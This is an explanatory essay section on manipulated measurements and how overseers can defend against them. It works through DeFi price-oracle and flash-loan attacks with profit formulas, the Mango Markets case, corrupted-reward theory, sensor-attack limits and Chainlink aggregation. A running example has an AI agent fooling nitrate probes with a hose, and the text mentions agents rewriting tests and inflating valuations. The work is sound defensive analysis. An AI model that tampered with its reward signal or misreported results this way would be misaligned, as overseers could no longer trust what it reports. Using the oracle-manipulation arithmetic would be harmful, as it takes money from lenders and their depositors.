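Blockchains provide the clearest arithmetic. A program on a blockchain cannot look up a price in the outside world by itself, so it depends on an oracle, a service that reports such facts to it. One simple kind of price oracle reads the current price from a pool that holds two currencies and trades one for the other. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, give the most common rule for such pools:

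*x* × *y* = *k*,

where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two currencies and *k* stays fixed. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 2,000,000 USDC (a token designed to be worth one dollar). The price of one ETH is *y*/*x*, or 2,000 USDC.

Someone who wants to multiply the price by *m* has to leave *x*/√*m* ETH and *y*√*m* USDC in the pool, since this keeps the product the same and multiplies the ratio by *m*. The buyer therefore pays in

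*y*(√*m* − 1).

Doubling the price takes 2,000,000 × 0.4142, or about 828,000 USDC, and the buyer receives 293 ETH in return.

Most of that money comes back. If the buyer sells the 293 ETH back to the pool before anyone else trades, the pool returns the full 828,000 USDC apart from fees, which come to about 5,000 if the pool charges 0.3% per trade. But if other traders act first, they sell ETH into the pool until the price is 2,000 again. The buyer has then paid 828,000 USDC for ETH worth 586,000 and has lost about 243,000. The general formula for this loss is

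*y*(√*m* + 1/√*m* − 2).

The table gives both amounts for this pool, leaving out fees.

| New price (USDC) | Capital needed (USDC) | Loss if others correct the price first (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,010 (+0.5%) | 5,000 | 12 |
| 2,200 (+10%) | 97,600 | 4,500 |
| 3,000 (+50%) | 449,000 | 82,500 |
| 4,000 (doubled) | 828,000 | 243,000 |
| 20,000 (ten times) | 4,325,000 | 2,957,000 |

Shifting a reading slightly takes very little money or effort. When ETH is trading at 2,000, a contract that pays $50,000 if the price ends the day above 2,005 gives its holder a reason to spend $12, plus a few dollars in fees, to push the price past that level. Similarly, in a month when nitrate would average 10.1 mg/L, just over the limit, very little tap water is enough to turn a failure into a pass.

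### Borrowed money and averaged prices

Moving the price further can be profitable when someone lends against the false price. Suppose a lending program uses the price of ETH from this pool and lends up to 75% of the value of any ETH that a borrower deposits. An attacker borrows 828,000 USDC and spends it on 293 ETH, which doubles the price to 4,000 USDC. The attacker deposits the 293 ETH with the lending program, which now values it at $1,172,000 and lends 879,000 USDC against it. The attacker then repays the first loan, abandons the deposit and keeps about 50,000 USDC before fees.

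Once other traders have corrected the price, the lender holds ETH worth 586,000 against a bad debt of 879,000. It has lost 293,000, of which 50,000 went to the attacker and 243,000 to those traders.

If the lender lends a share *L* of the collateral's value, the attacker's profit is

*y*(√*m* − 1)(*L*√*m* − 1).

With *L* at 75%, this is positive for any price rise above about 78%, and it grows quickly. Quadrupling the price would earn the attacker a million dollars if the lender had three million to lend.

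The attacker does not need to be rich, because they can use a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid, with a fee, within the same transaction. Xiong and colleagues explain that if the repayment fails, the blockchain reverses the entire transaction and the money returns to the lender. A failed attack therefore costs little more than the network's charge for running it, and the attacker can try again. Nobody else can trade during the transaction, so nobody can correct the price before the attack is complete. In the profitability test, *C* is then only the fees.

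One common defence is a time-weighted average price, which weights each price by how long it lasted. A price that an attacker creates and reverses within one transaction lasts no time, so a flash loan by itself cannot move the average. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, so a 30-minute average covers 150 blocks. To double that average by distorting only one block, an attacker would have to push the price to 151 times its normal level. In the example pool, the attacker would need about $22.6 million and would lose $20.7 million of it if other traders then corrected the price.

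Xiong and colleagues built a set of defences, including averaging and an automatic halt, that cut the price distortion in simulated attacks from 55.56% to less than 5%.

But averaging depends on other people trading to correct the price. The attacker would lose the $20.7 million to those traders, and an obscure token may not have any. An attacker with enough money of their own could then hold the price at double for the whole half hour, sell everything back and lose little more than the fees. Someone who controls which transactions go into several consecutive blocks could get a similar result by leaving out the correcting trades.

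An average also lags behind the real price. Suppose the price of ETH suddenly falls from 2,000 to 1,000 USDC. Fifteen minutes later, the 30-minute average is still 1,500, and the lender will lend 1,125 USDC for every ETH deposited. A borrower can buy ETH at 1,000, deposit it and keep the loan, making a profit of 125 USDC per ETH without manipulating anything. Lengthening the window makes manipulation more expensive, but it also makes this problem worse.

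The lender's depositors bear these losses. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, list manipulation and delay among the risks that public price oracles create for depositors. They also point out that any change to such a lender's settings takes effect only after a fixed delay, so its operators cannot step in during a crisis.

### Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg carried out a much larger version of this attack in October 2022 on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform where users could borrow against the market value of their positions. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the attack. Eisenberg opened two accounts and had them take opposite sides of a bet on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges.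 As the price rose, the account that had bet on a rise gained value, and he borrowed against it. He then sold the MNGO, and as the price fell, the other account gained value and he borrowed against that one too.

He borrowed over $100 million in total, effectively everything on the platform. He later returned $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025).

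Eisenberg publicly called his actions a "highly profitable trading strategy" and maintained that they were legal. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 a federal judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions, although he found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York, which leaves open a case in another district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because Eisenberg had not made a false statement. Mango had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay a loan, and its software had measured the collateral's market value automatically.

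Prosecutors have appealed, arguing that "borrow" already implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). They also argue that Mango's algorithm was ordinary computer code under human control, since people could pause or change the platform and did so after the attack.

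The acquittal matters to anyone who pays for measured outcomes because it lowers *qF*. After running the hose, the plant's operator could argue, much as Eisenberg did, that the probes correctly measured the water that touched them and that the operator never said anything about the rest of the river. Whether or not the appeal succeeds, it would be sensible for the city's contract to explicitly forbid interference with the probes and to base the bonus on the water in the river rather than on the reading.

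Even a clear rule can be hard to apply to trading. WilmerHale also discusses a bank client that needed about £2.25 billion in 2011 and agreed to buy it at the 3 p.m. "fix", a daily benchmark exchange rate. The bank bought £1.2 billion in the last six minutes before the fix. The fix was the day's highest price, and the bank made about $7 million. But a dealer who has to deliver that much currency has an honest reason to buy some in advance. An appeals court overturned the fraud conviction of the bank's head of currency trading after the Supreme Court rejected the legal theory behind it. The pound trades in enormous volumes, so a busy market is little protection if the measurement is taken at only one moment of the day.

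### Whether trading losses keep an agent honest

Some researchers see market results as a good way to correct AI agents because a loss is hard to dispute. *OOM-RL* (Liu and Chen, April 2026), short for "out-of-money reinforcement learning", describes an earlier period of the AI-built trading system, when its gains might have been luck. Liu and Chen object that, under the usual methods, human reviewers reward code that looks convincing and agents with access to the tests may rewrite them. They write that financial markets "cannot be flattered or trivially exploited".

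Their experience partly supports this. Before going live, the system had looked very profitable in a simulation that ignored trading costs, using a strategy that traded 67 times the account's value each year. In the real market, each purchase or sale cost about 0.08%, which at that pace comes to more than 5% of the account a year. The model could not have changed the live results through anything it wrote. Over the first four months of live trading, from July 2024, the account gained only 2.16% while the market index was rising at an annual rate of 48%. At its worst, the account was 16.9% below its peak.

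However, the model received no further training in response to the losses. When the account did badly, a human expert worked out why and wrote instructions for the next version of the code. The most important change, from daily to weekly trading, was a human decision that followed a conversation with the model about the losses. The model could not dispute the losses, but it helped explain them, and a persuasive wrong explanation would have led to the wrong fix.

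Good results were also less informative than the early losses. In the last five months the account grew at an annual rate of 34%, but Liu and Chen consider the evidence of skill inconclusive (*p* = 0.094 for the account's alpha). Over the whole 20 months, a simple mix of cash, an index fund, bonds and gold returned 39.8%, while the trading system returned 30.1%.

Liu and Chen also write that the agent "cannot manipulate the exchange's order book", the list of offers to buy and sell. This seems right for their system, which bought shares in large Chinese companies without borrowing, while the two researchers kept a veto over every transaction. But it does not hold for markets in general. Even their trading costs included market impact, because their orders moved prices slightly. A buyer who pushes up the price pays more for new shares, but also gains on the shares it already owns if somebody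 values them at the latest price.

Suppose an agent holds 500 ETH and 1,000,000 USDC, worth $2,000,000 in total, and its developer values the holdings at the example pool's current price at the end of each month. Just before the valuation, the agent spends 97,600 USDC on ETH from the pool, which raises the price by 10%. The developer then values the holdings at $2,104,800 and records a profit of nearly $105,000. After other traders correct the price, the holdings are worth $1,995,500, so the agent has actually lost $4,500.

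Scoring the agent on its cash would prevent this. If the agent had to sell all its ETH to the pool at the end of the month, it would finish with 1,666,667 USDC whether or not it had pushed the price up first (ignoring fees). Real sales are expensive, as Kumar and colleagues noted about their imaginary trading firm, and here the agent would receive $333,000 less than the ETH is worth at the normal price. The developer can avoid this loss by using the pool's formula to calculate what a sale would bring in, and using that figure as the score without selling anything. The calculation has to include every account the agent controls, since the agent could otherwise push the price up and take the loss in one account while showing the gain in another. An ordinary stock exchange has no exact formula, so the developer would have to estimate how far a sale would lower the price.

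Trading losses are therefore probably good feedback when the account is small compared with the market, the valuation uses prices that the agent's own trades cannot noticeably move, and no hidden account can absorb a loss. A drift in the agent's holdings towards thinly traded assets is worth watching for, because their prices are easiest to move. Liu and Chen found that their final portfolio leaned towards the less liquid shares in its index. That is not a sign of manipulation and matters little among large companies, but the same drift towards obscure tokens would be a warning.

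Cash is also a limited measure because it does not show how the agent earned it. Eisenberg's $100 million was real money, so an agent rewarded for cash would have scored very well by doing what he did.

For agents that do not trade, Liu and Chen suggest a fixed computing budget, so that an agent that writes wasteful code runs out of money. They have not tested this. An agent could also manipulate its cloud bill by running its work on another team's account. This is plausible, given that five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers in July.

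## How many independent readings are enough

Suppose the city receives a month of nitrate readings averaging 6 mg/L. The river may be clean, or the agent may have run tap water past the probes. The readings would be the same in either case, so the city can't find out which is true by reading the probes more often. It needs information from outside the score, either a reading it has good reason to trust or a limit on how many readings could be false at once. Researchers in reinforcement learning and in control engineering have worked out how many readings are enough for a given limit, and their answers are nearly the same.

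### A world and its opposite

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes. If *T*(*s*) is the true reward in state *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the observed reward is

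*C*(*s*, *T*(*s*)).

In an honest state, *C* leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and *C* then returns 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything from the start.

The state is how the agent runs the plant in a given month. It either doses the tanks properly or uses the hose, and the probes show a pass either way. In the ordinary world, dosing cleans the river (a true reward of 1) and the hose does not (0). In a hypothetical opposite world, dosing pollutes the river and the probes wrongly show a pass, while the hose cleans the river and the probes are right. The readings are identical in both worlds, so the agent will act the same way in both.

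An agent that doses in *d* months out of twelve gets *d* clean months in the ordinary world and 12 − *d* in the opposite one. Twelve were possible in each, so its regret is 12 − *d* in the ordinary world and *d* in the opposite one. These add up to 12, so its regret is at least 6 in one of the two worlds. Since the largest possible regret is 12, no agent can guarantee a regret of less than half the maximum.

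The general proof works the same way. To build the opposite of any world, replace each true reward *T*(*s*) with 1 − *T*(*s*), and replace *C*(*s*, *x*) with *C*(*s*, 1 − *x*). The two changes cancel out, so the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose that over *t* steps the highest possible total in the original world is *M* and the lowest is *m*. An agent that earns *G* there earns *t* − *G* in the opposite world, where the highest possible total is *t* − *m*. Its two regrets are therefore

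*M* − *G* and *G* − *m*.

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to *M* − *m* whatever it does, so one of them is at least half of that. If we start from the world where *M* − *m* is largest, the larger regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could suffer. Everitt and colleagues call the result a no-free-lunch theorem.

People know from chemistry, not from the probes, that the opposite world, in which a hose of tap water cleans a river, is absurd. Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because observed reward has no connection with true reward if any corruption function is possible. They conclude that a designer must specify precisely how the two are connected. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *partial identifiability* for a similar difficulty, in which several reward functions are equally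 plausible given the same feedback.

### Why it is not enough to know that some scores are false

Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward is never far from the true one, because all their examples violate it. The hose violates it too, by making 14 look like 6.

Another option is to assume that only a limited share of observations is false. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) both assume that an adversary replaces each observed reward with some fixed probability. Repetition helps in this case, because if one reading in ten is false at random, the median of a thousand readings will be close to the truth. But a hose falsifies every reading for as long as it runs, so a month of 720 hourly readings is no better than a single reading.

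Everitt and colleagues instead let *q* be the maximum number of corrupt states. They consider a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected true reward. This learner uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it has no reason to inflate that reward. It can still do almost as badly as possible, even if only two states are corrupt, it can move freely between states, and there are many good states.

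For example, suppose the agent can run the plant in ten ways, with observed scores of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0, and knows that at most two of these scores are false. After trying all ten, it settles on the one its initial probabilities favour, say the one that scored 1.0. But it cannot rule out that this setting's true score is 0.1 and that the setting that scored 0.1 has a true score of 1.0. Only two scores would then be false, and there would be just as many good settings as if all the scores were true. If so, the agent loses 0.9 every month forever. With *n* settings the loss is 1 − 1/*n*, and an agent that pursues the highest observed score can lose the same amount.

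A more intelligent learner would have the same problem, because it would have no more information. It sees a setting's score only while using that setting, so it never gets evidence that the score is inflated.

The theorem describes a worst case. The learner would usually do better if false scores were scattered at random, but an agent that looks for high scores is especially likely to find the inflated ones. Choosing at random among several high-scoring settings can reduce the loss, though it does not show which score is false.

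### Observing a state from elsewhere

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, a household robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Corruption then depends on the state from which the agent makes the observation, rather than the state it observes.

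"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states, at most *q* of which are corrupt. In the second case, more than *q* observations are uncorrupted and therefore agree, so the majority is right.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt vantage point. The first two rows of the table come from it, and the third is a variation on it. Each pair gives the reward of state 1, then that of state 2.

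| Arrangement | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state shows only its own reward | (0, unknown) | (unknown, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Each state shows both rewards, and they agree | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Each state shows both rewards, and they disagree | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

In the first row, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both observations to be false. In the second, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean both vantage points were corrupt, so two are enough for the agent to know the truth. The theorem requires three because two might disagree, as in the last row, and then the agent can't tell which one to believe.

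The proof shows that learning is possible, but not that it is fast. The agent explores at random. For a world with 100 states and four actions, where getting from any state to any other takes at most ten steps on average, the proof's upper limit on the expected time is about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps.

The theorem also assumes that honest vantage points show the true reward. A supervisor who misunderstands the task will misjudge it from every vantage point, and Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing such errors under different assumptions. Watching an expert may not provide enough vantage points, because the expert's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. In their example, an agent misperceives a person's actions in one state, wrongly concludes that the person wants to be there, and stays in that state.

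The technician's bottle gives the city a sample taken without the plant's own equipment. If the city can trust that sample, it does not need enough independent readings to outnumber the probes. But the condition has to hold for every state, and a sample taken on Tuesday does not show what the agent did on Wednesday.

### The same rule in control engineering

Control engineers face a similar problem when an attacker falsifies some of a machine's sensor readings. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, ask when a computer can work out the machine's true state despite the false readings. They mention earlier work in which they and colleagues showed how to attack the speed measurements of a car's anti-lock brakes so that the driver loses control.

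Engineers call a system observable if its measurements over time, together with its known inputs, determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada consider systems that follow linear equations and have no random measurement noise. They prove that when an attacker controls up to *q* sensors, a computer can recover the state if and only if the system remains observable after the removal of any 2*q* sensors.

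To see why, suppose two different states could each explain the readings by treating at most *q* sensors as false. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2*q* sensors as false. The remaining sensors are honest under both explanations, so they would give the same readings in both states. But if those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states cannot be different.

The condition is also necessary. If removing some set of 2*q* sensors makes the system unobservable, two different states produce the same readings on the remaining sensors. An attacker can then falsify half of the removed set so that the full readings fit both states equally well. Recovery is therefore impossible if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

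When every sensor measures the same quantity, the condition reduces to having at least 2*q* + 1 of them. Otherwise, the total number of sensors can be misleading. A plant with two nitrate probes and three flow meters has five sensors, but it cannot correct one false nitrate reading, because removing the two probes leaves nothing that measures nitrate.

Sewage treatment relies on bacteria and does not follow linear equations. In *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*, Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020) extend part of the result to nonlinear systems. They also require more than 2*q* sensors, and the sensors left after removing any 2*q* must be enough to estimate the state reliably. They show that these conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

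One method compares estimates from different groups of sensors. With five probes, two of them possibly false, it makes an estimate from each of the ten groups of three and compares it with estimates from each of the three probes alone. It then uses the group whose estimates disagree least. This becomes slow with many sensors, since 31 sensors with up to ten attacked give more than 44 million groups to compare. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) used a logic solver that rules out many groups at once. With 15 sensors, it was about ten times as fast as checking every group.

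### Noticing a false reading takes fewer sensors than correcting it

Mishra and colleagues also explain the rule using error-correcting codes, which let a computer repair a message when some of its symbols are lost or changed. Suppose a system remains observable after losing any *m* sensors, but not always after losing *m* + 1. Any two different states then produce different readings on at least *m* + 1 sensors. An attacker who changes *m* readings or fewer cannot make one state look exactly like another, so an overseer can detect the attack. To correct the readings, the overseer needs them to remain closer to those of the true state than to those of any other, which is possible only if the attacker changes fewer than (*m* + 1)/2 of them.

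For independent readings of a single quantity, without noise, the limits are as follows.

| Readings | False readings the overseer can detect | False readings the overseer can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If four probes read 6 and one reads 14, the city can tell that something is wrong, but a majority vote would give the wrong answer, 6. If all five read 6, the city has no disagreement to alert it to the problem.

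Mishra and colleagues describe an example with five sensors, two of which an attacker controls. One sensor reads the same in both of two possible states. Of the other four, two fit the first state and two fit the second, so either pair could be false. The city would be equally unable to tell which pair was false if it replaced one nitrate probe with a flow meter and the other four probes read 6, 6, 14 and 14.

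Detection may be enough if the city can do something useful when the readings disagree, such as withholding the bonus and sending a technician. Two probes and a few technician visits might then cost less than five probes. But the rival contractor could delay the payment by corrupting just one probe. The technician also has to arrive before the agent can clean up the outfall.

Readings from real probes never match exactly, which makes both tasks harder. Mishra and colleagues account for noise by checking, over a long period, whether the readings from a group of sensors differ by more than noise alone would explain. They prove that the average error of the resulting estimate is about the same as the error an attacker could force even on someone who knew which sensors to ignore. In one simulation with two of five sensors under attack, the three unattacked sensors were the only one of the ten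 possible groups of three to pass the check.

A small falsification can pass such a check. It distorts the estimate only slightly, but it can still determine whether the bonus is paid when nitrate is close to the limit.

### What the median does

The city uses a simpler method, taking the median of its five probes each hour. Suppose the river is at 14 and the agent makes two of the probes read 6. In order, the readings might be

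6, 6, **13.9**, 14.0, 14.2.

The median is 13.9, so the false readings have hardly any effect. If the agent falsifies a third probe, the order becomes

6, 6, **6**, 14.0, 14.2,

and the median drops all the way to 6.

An average would be easier to manipulate. If the agent lowered the same two readings to 3.9 instead of 6, the average of all five would fall just below 10, while the median would still be 13.9. The median also works if the agent falsifies different probes each hour, as long as it never falsifies more than two at once. Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors, as do Mishra and colleagues.

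As long as fewer than half of the readings are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest readings. If it were above every honest reading, it and all the readings above it would be false, and those make up at least half of the total. But the attacker can still move the median within the honest range. If the three honest probes read 9.8, 10.1 and 10.4, two false low readings make the median 9.8 and two false high ones make it 10.4. The attacker can therefore choose which side of the limit the hour falls on. More accurate probes would narrow this range, but adding probes of the same quality would not.

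### When readings fail together

All these counts assume that corrupting one reading does not corrupt the others. To see how much this matters, suppose that each of the five probes is false with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The chance that at least three are false is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Now add a 5% chance of a single cause, such as the hose, that falsifies all five. The chance of a false majority rises to

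0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 0.058,

or 5.8%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. More probes are of little use against it.

| Probes | Chance of a false majority if probes fail separately | With a 5% common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Buying 16 more probes would reduce the risk only from 5.8% to 5.0%. If the city kept its five probes and reduced the chance of a common cause to 1%, perhaps by moving some to another part of the river, the risk would be 1.8%.

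An intelligent attacker does not act at random, so these probabilities are only a guide. Counting the separate acts needed to falsify a majority is often more useful. If each probe costs $200 to falsify and the agent must falsify them one at a time, falsifying three of five probes costs $600, and falsifying 11 of 21 costs $2,200. If one hose reaches every probe, the cost is about $200 in both cases.

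Pyth, a network that supplies prices to blockchains, gives a similar example with three publishers. If two of them share the same equipment and method, so that they always fail together, the feed is offline 1.99% of the time. An estimate that treats all three as independent is far too low.

### False data that pass a consistency check

Sensors that measure different things can also check one another, because physical laws connect their readings. Suppose a main pipe carries 100 litres per second and splits into two branches that carry 60 and 40. If someone changes the first branch's reading to 50, the branch readings no longer add up to 100, which reveals a problem. But if the same person also changes the main pipe's reading to 90, the readings add up again.

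This matches the rule for detection. Any two of the meters are enough to calculate the third flow, so the system remains observable if it loses any one meter. The operator can therefore detect one false reading, but cannot correct it or detect two readings falsified together.

Electricity companies run a much larger version of this check. *Data Injection Attacks on Smart Grids with Multiple Adversaries* (2016) describes the usual procedure. A computer finds the state of the grid that best fits all the measurements, then calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual measurements and those this state would produce. If the sum of the squared residuals is too large, the computer looks for the measurements responsible and discards them.

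The procedure works well against isolated faults, but an attacker who coordinates several false measurements can make them fit a possible state of the grid. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews early research on such attacks, much of it based on a simplified linear model of the grid. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) show that the weakness remains in the more realistic alternating-current model. A residual test may fail to detect false measurements that obey the laws of power flow, so Xiao and Weng recommend adding defences that do not depend on consistency.

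One such defence is to protect a well-chosen set of sensors. In the pipe example, if the operator protects only the main meter, an attacker can still change the branch readings from 60 and 40 to 50 and 50. The operator has to protect two meters to be sure of all three flows. But if the contract pays only for the total flow, protecting the main meter is enough. By the same reasoning, the city should probably begin by protecting whatever measures nitrate in the river, even if the plant has dozens of other instruments that could support a consistency check.

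### How Chainlink combines reports

Chainlink is the largest provider of blockchain oracles, and its price feeds apply these ideas with real money at stake. *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. A group of computers, called nodes, each look up a price. One node, the leader, collects signed reports from the others and sorts them into a list. Once enough nodes have approved the list, one or more of them send it to a program on the blockchain, which publishes the median.

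A median can withstand almost half of its inputs being false, but the protocol tolerates fewer than a third of the nodes being faulty because some nodes may not answer. The feed for the price of ether in dollars has 31 nodes and tolerates ten faulty ones. Those ten may stay silent, so the leader must be able to proceed with 21 reports. But if the ten missing nodes are honest and merely slow, ten of the 21 reports could be false, leaving eleven honest reports, just enough for a majority.

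The median therefore stays within the range of honest reports, but Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Validity Is Not Enough* that this range can be wide. They examined 84,097 lists of ether prices from March 2021 to June 2025 and removed those that were incomplete or contained suspicious values. The widest of the remaining lists ran from $3,076.76 to $3,510.31, a spread of 13.13%. The market was moving quickly at the time, and the nodes use different sources.

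Ten colluding nodes could exploit such a spread by all reporting very high prices. With an honest leader, this would move the median up by about seven places in the sorted list on average. A dishonest leader could move it further by including only the 21 highest reports and pretending that the others never arrived. In simulations based on the historical prices, Zhai and colleagues found that faulty nodes could shift the published price by up to 8.47%.

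Zhai and colleagues also list some strange reports. In one case, two nodes reported prices of $4,810.35 and $4,813.19 while all the others were between $3,843 and $3,873. In another, two nodes reported prices of about $27 billion that differed by one dollar. The median filtered out these reports, as intended. Zhai and colleagues say the causes are almost impossible to identify without the nodes' internal records. Still, two nearly identical absurd prices look more like the result of a shared source or software fault than two separate accidents.

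The number of data sources matters as well as the number of nodes. Chainlink (2020) describes combining prices in three layers: data companies combine prices from many exchanges, each node takes the median of several data companies' prices, and the network takes the median of the nodes' prices. But according to Chainlink's *Data Sources*, its feeds for cryptocurrency prices use "3+" data companies or market data vendors. If a feed had only three and two of them were wrong in the same way, it could publish a false price even if all 31 nodes followed the protocol. Chainlink's *Price Feeds* acknowledges that the data for some feeds can come from only one source.

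*DORA* (2023), a proposal for another oracle network, applies the counting rule to the sources as well. If up to *f* sources may be faulty, every node has to consult 2*f* + 1 of them and take the median. This works only if the sources are independent, which two data companies are not if they take most of their prices from the same exchange.

The software can be a common cause of failure too. Breidenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out an error that disables the whole network at once, for example when every node receives the same malformed message. Chainlink reduced this risk by keeping an older protocol available as a fallback.

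### Counting groups at the plant

If the city paid 31 contractors to read its five probes, the readings could have the same flaw as a feed with one source. A better approach is to list everything that could falsify several readings at once, then group the readings that share a cause. The five probes share a pipe, a maintenance crew and a computer, so they form a single group.

Suppose the city adds an automatic station downstream, run by the national environment agency, and a weekly bottle sample that a laboratory collects itself. The agent uses the hose, so all five probes read 6. The station's reading is 13.5 after allowing for the river's own water, and the bottle sample's is 14. The median of all seven readings is 6, because the probes outnumber the other sources. If the city instead takes one value each from the probes, the station and the bottle sample, the median of 6, 13.5 and 14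 is 13.5.

With three groups the city can correct one false group, and with five it could correct two. The readings need to cover the same period, so the city would have to compare the bottle with the probe readings from the hour when the laboratory filled it. A probe whose location the agent does not know could form another group if the agent's crew does not maintain it. People also need to be grouped by what they share. Five inspectors from one firm count as one group, as do a thousand votes if one investor owns all the voting tokens.

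The city cannot tell from the readings how many independent groups there are, because a hose that reaches every probe would make them all agree. It has to find out who maintains and calibrates each instrument and who transmits its readings, and check again when contracts change. If the firm that services the probes also took over the downstream station, the three groups would become two. The city could then tell that one group was false but not which one, so it could not correct the error.

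## Protecting sensors, data links and graders

Adding independent readings means an attacker has to falsify more of them, and the city can also make each one harder to falsify. Most protections cover only one link of the channel, so the designer needs to know which attacks each protection stops and which it does not.

### At the sensor

As the simplest protection, the city could lock its probes in a steel housing that only its own technicians can open, and stop the agent's crew from calibrating them. This prevents the trick with the mislabelled test solution. It also prevents the one with the hose if the housing encloses the stretch of pipe just upstream. The agent could still send the worst water to the river by another route, such as a storm overflow.

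A sensor should also be placed where strangers can't easily reach it, unlike the Paris thermometer beside a public road. The city could put a probe far downstream, where no hose could change the water around it, but the river would dilute the plant's discharge. If the plant supplies a tenth of the river's flow and the water upstream contains 2 mg/L of nitrate, the downstream concentration is 3.2 mg/L when the treated water is at 14 mg/L and 2.8 mg/L when it is at the limit of 10 mg/L. A calibration error of 0.5 mg/L could hide the difference.

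Locking up a sensor does not protect it from false signals if it relies on signals from outside. Satellite positioning receivers calculate their position from radio signals that are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian signals carry no proof of their origin. A nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations, causing the receiver to calculate a false position. A vehicle's lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. An attacker who fires well-timed pulses back at it can make it detect nonexistent objects or miss real ones. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on real equipment.

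The usual defence is to compare the sensor with another that relies on different physics. If a lorry's satellite position jumps by five kilometres while its wheels have turned only a hundred times, one of the two readings is wrong. This catches crude spoofing, but an attacker who shifts the false position slowly can stay within the wheel sensor's normal error.

The city can run a similar check at the wastewater plant. Bacteria remove the nitrate, and the plant feeds them methanol, so the city can roughly predict the nitrate going out from the nitrate coming in, the flow and the methanol dose. If the prediction is 13 and the probes read 6, the city has a reason to investigate.

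But the agent keeps the dosing log, so it can falsify the inputs to this check as well. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the counting rule for sensors to cover attacks on inputs. Suppose an attacker controls up to *r* inputs and *s* sensors of a linear system. The operator can work out the system's true state if and only if the remaining readings would still determine it no matter which 2*s* sensors were removed and which 2*r* inputs were unknown. Recovery still requires that the attacker control fewer than half the sensors, but there is no such general limit for inputs. In some systems, the operator can recover the state even if the attacker controls every input.

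The wastewater plant is probably not one of them, because the prediction depends heavily on the dose. The city should take the dose from its own meter, or at least compare the log with the methanol supplier's invoices.

### On the data link

A digital signature protects a reading on its way to the city. The probe contains a secret key and uses it to calculate a code for each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If the plant's computer changes a 14 to a 6, the code no longer matches. Including a serial number and the time in each signed message also exposes missing readings and old messages that have been resent.

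**A signature shows who sent a reading, but not that the reading is true.** If someone puts a probe in tap water instead of the water it is meant to measure, its readings will still carry valid signatures. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, explain that keys and passwords separate insiders from outsiders on a network, but anyone with authorised access to the physical equipment is also a potential attacker. In their example, a disgruntled former employee got into the control computers of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and issued commands that caused a series of faults. They class this as an insider attack, which credential checks don't stop because the attacker has the credentials needed to issue commands.

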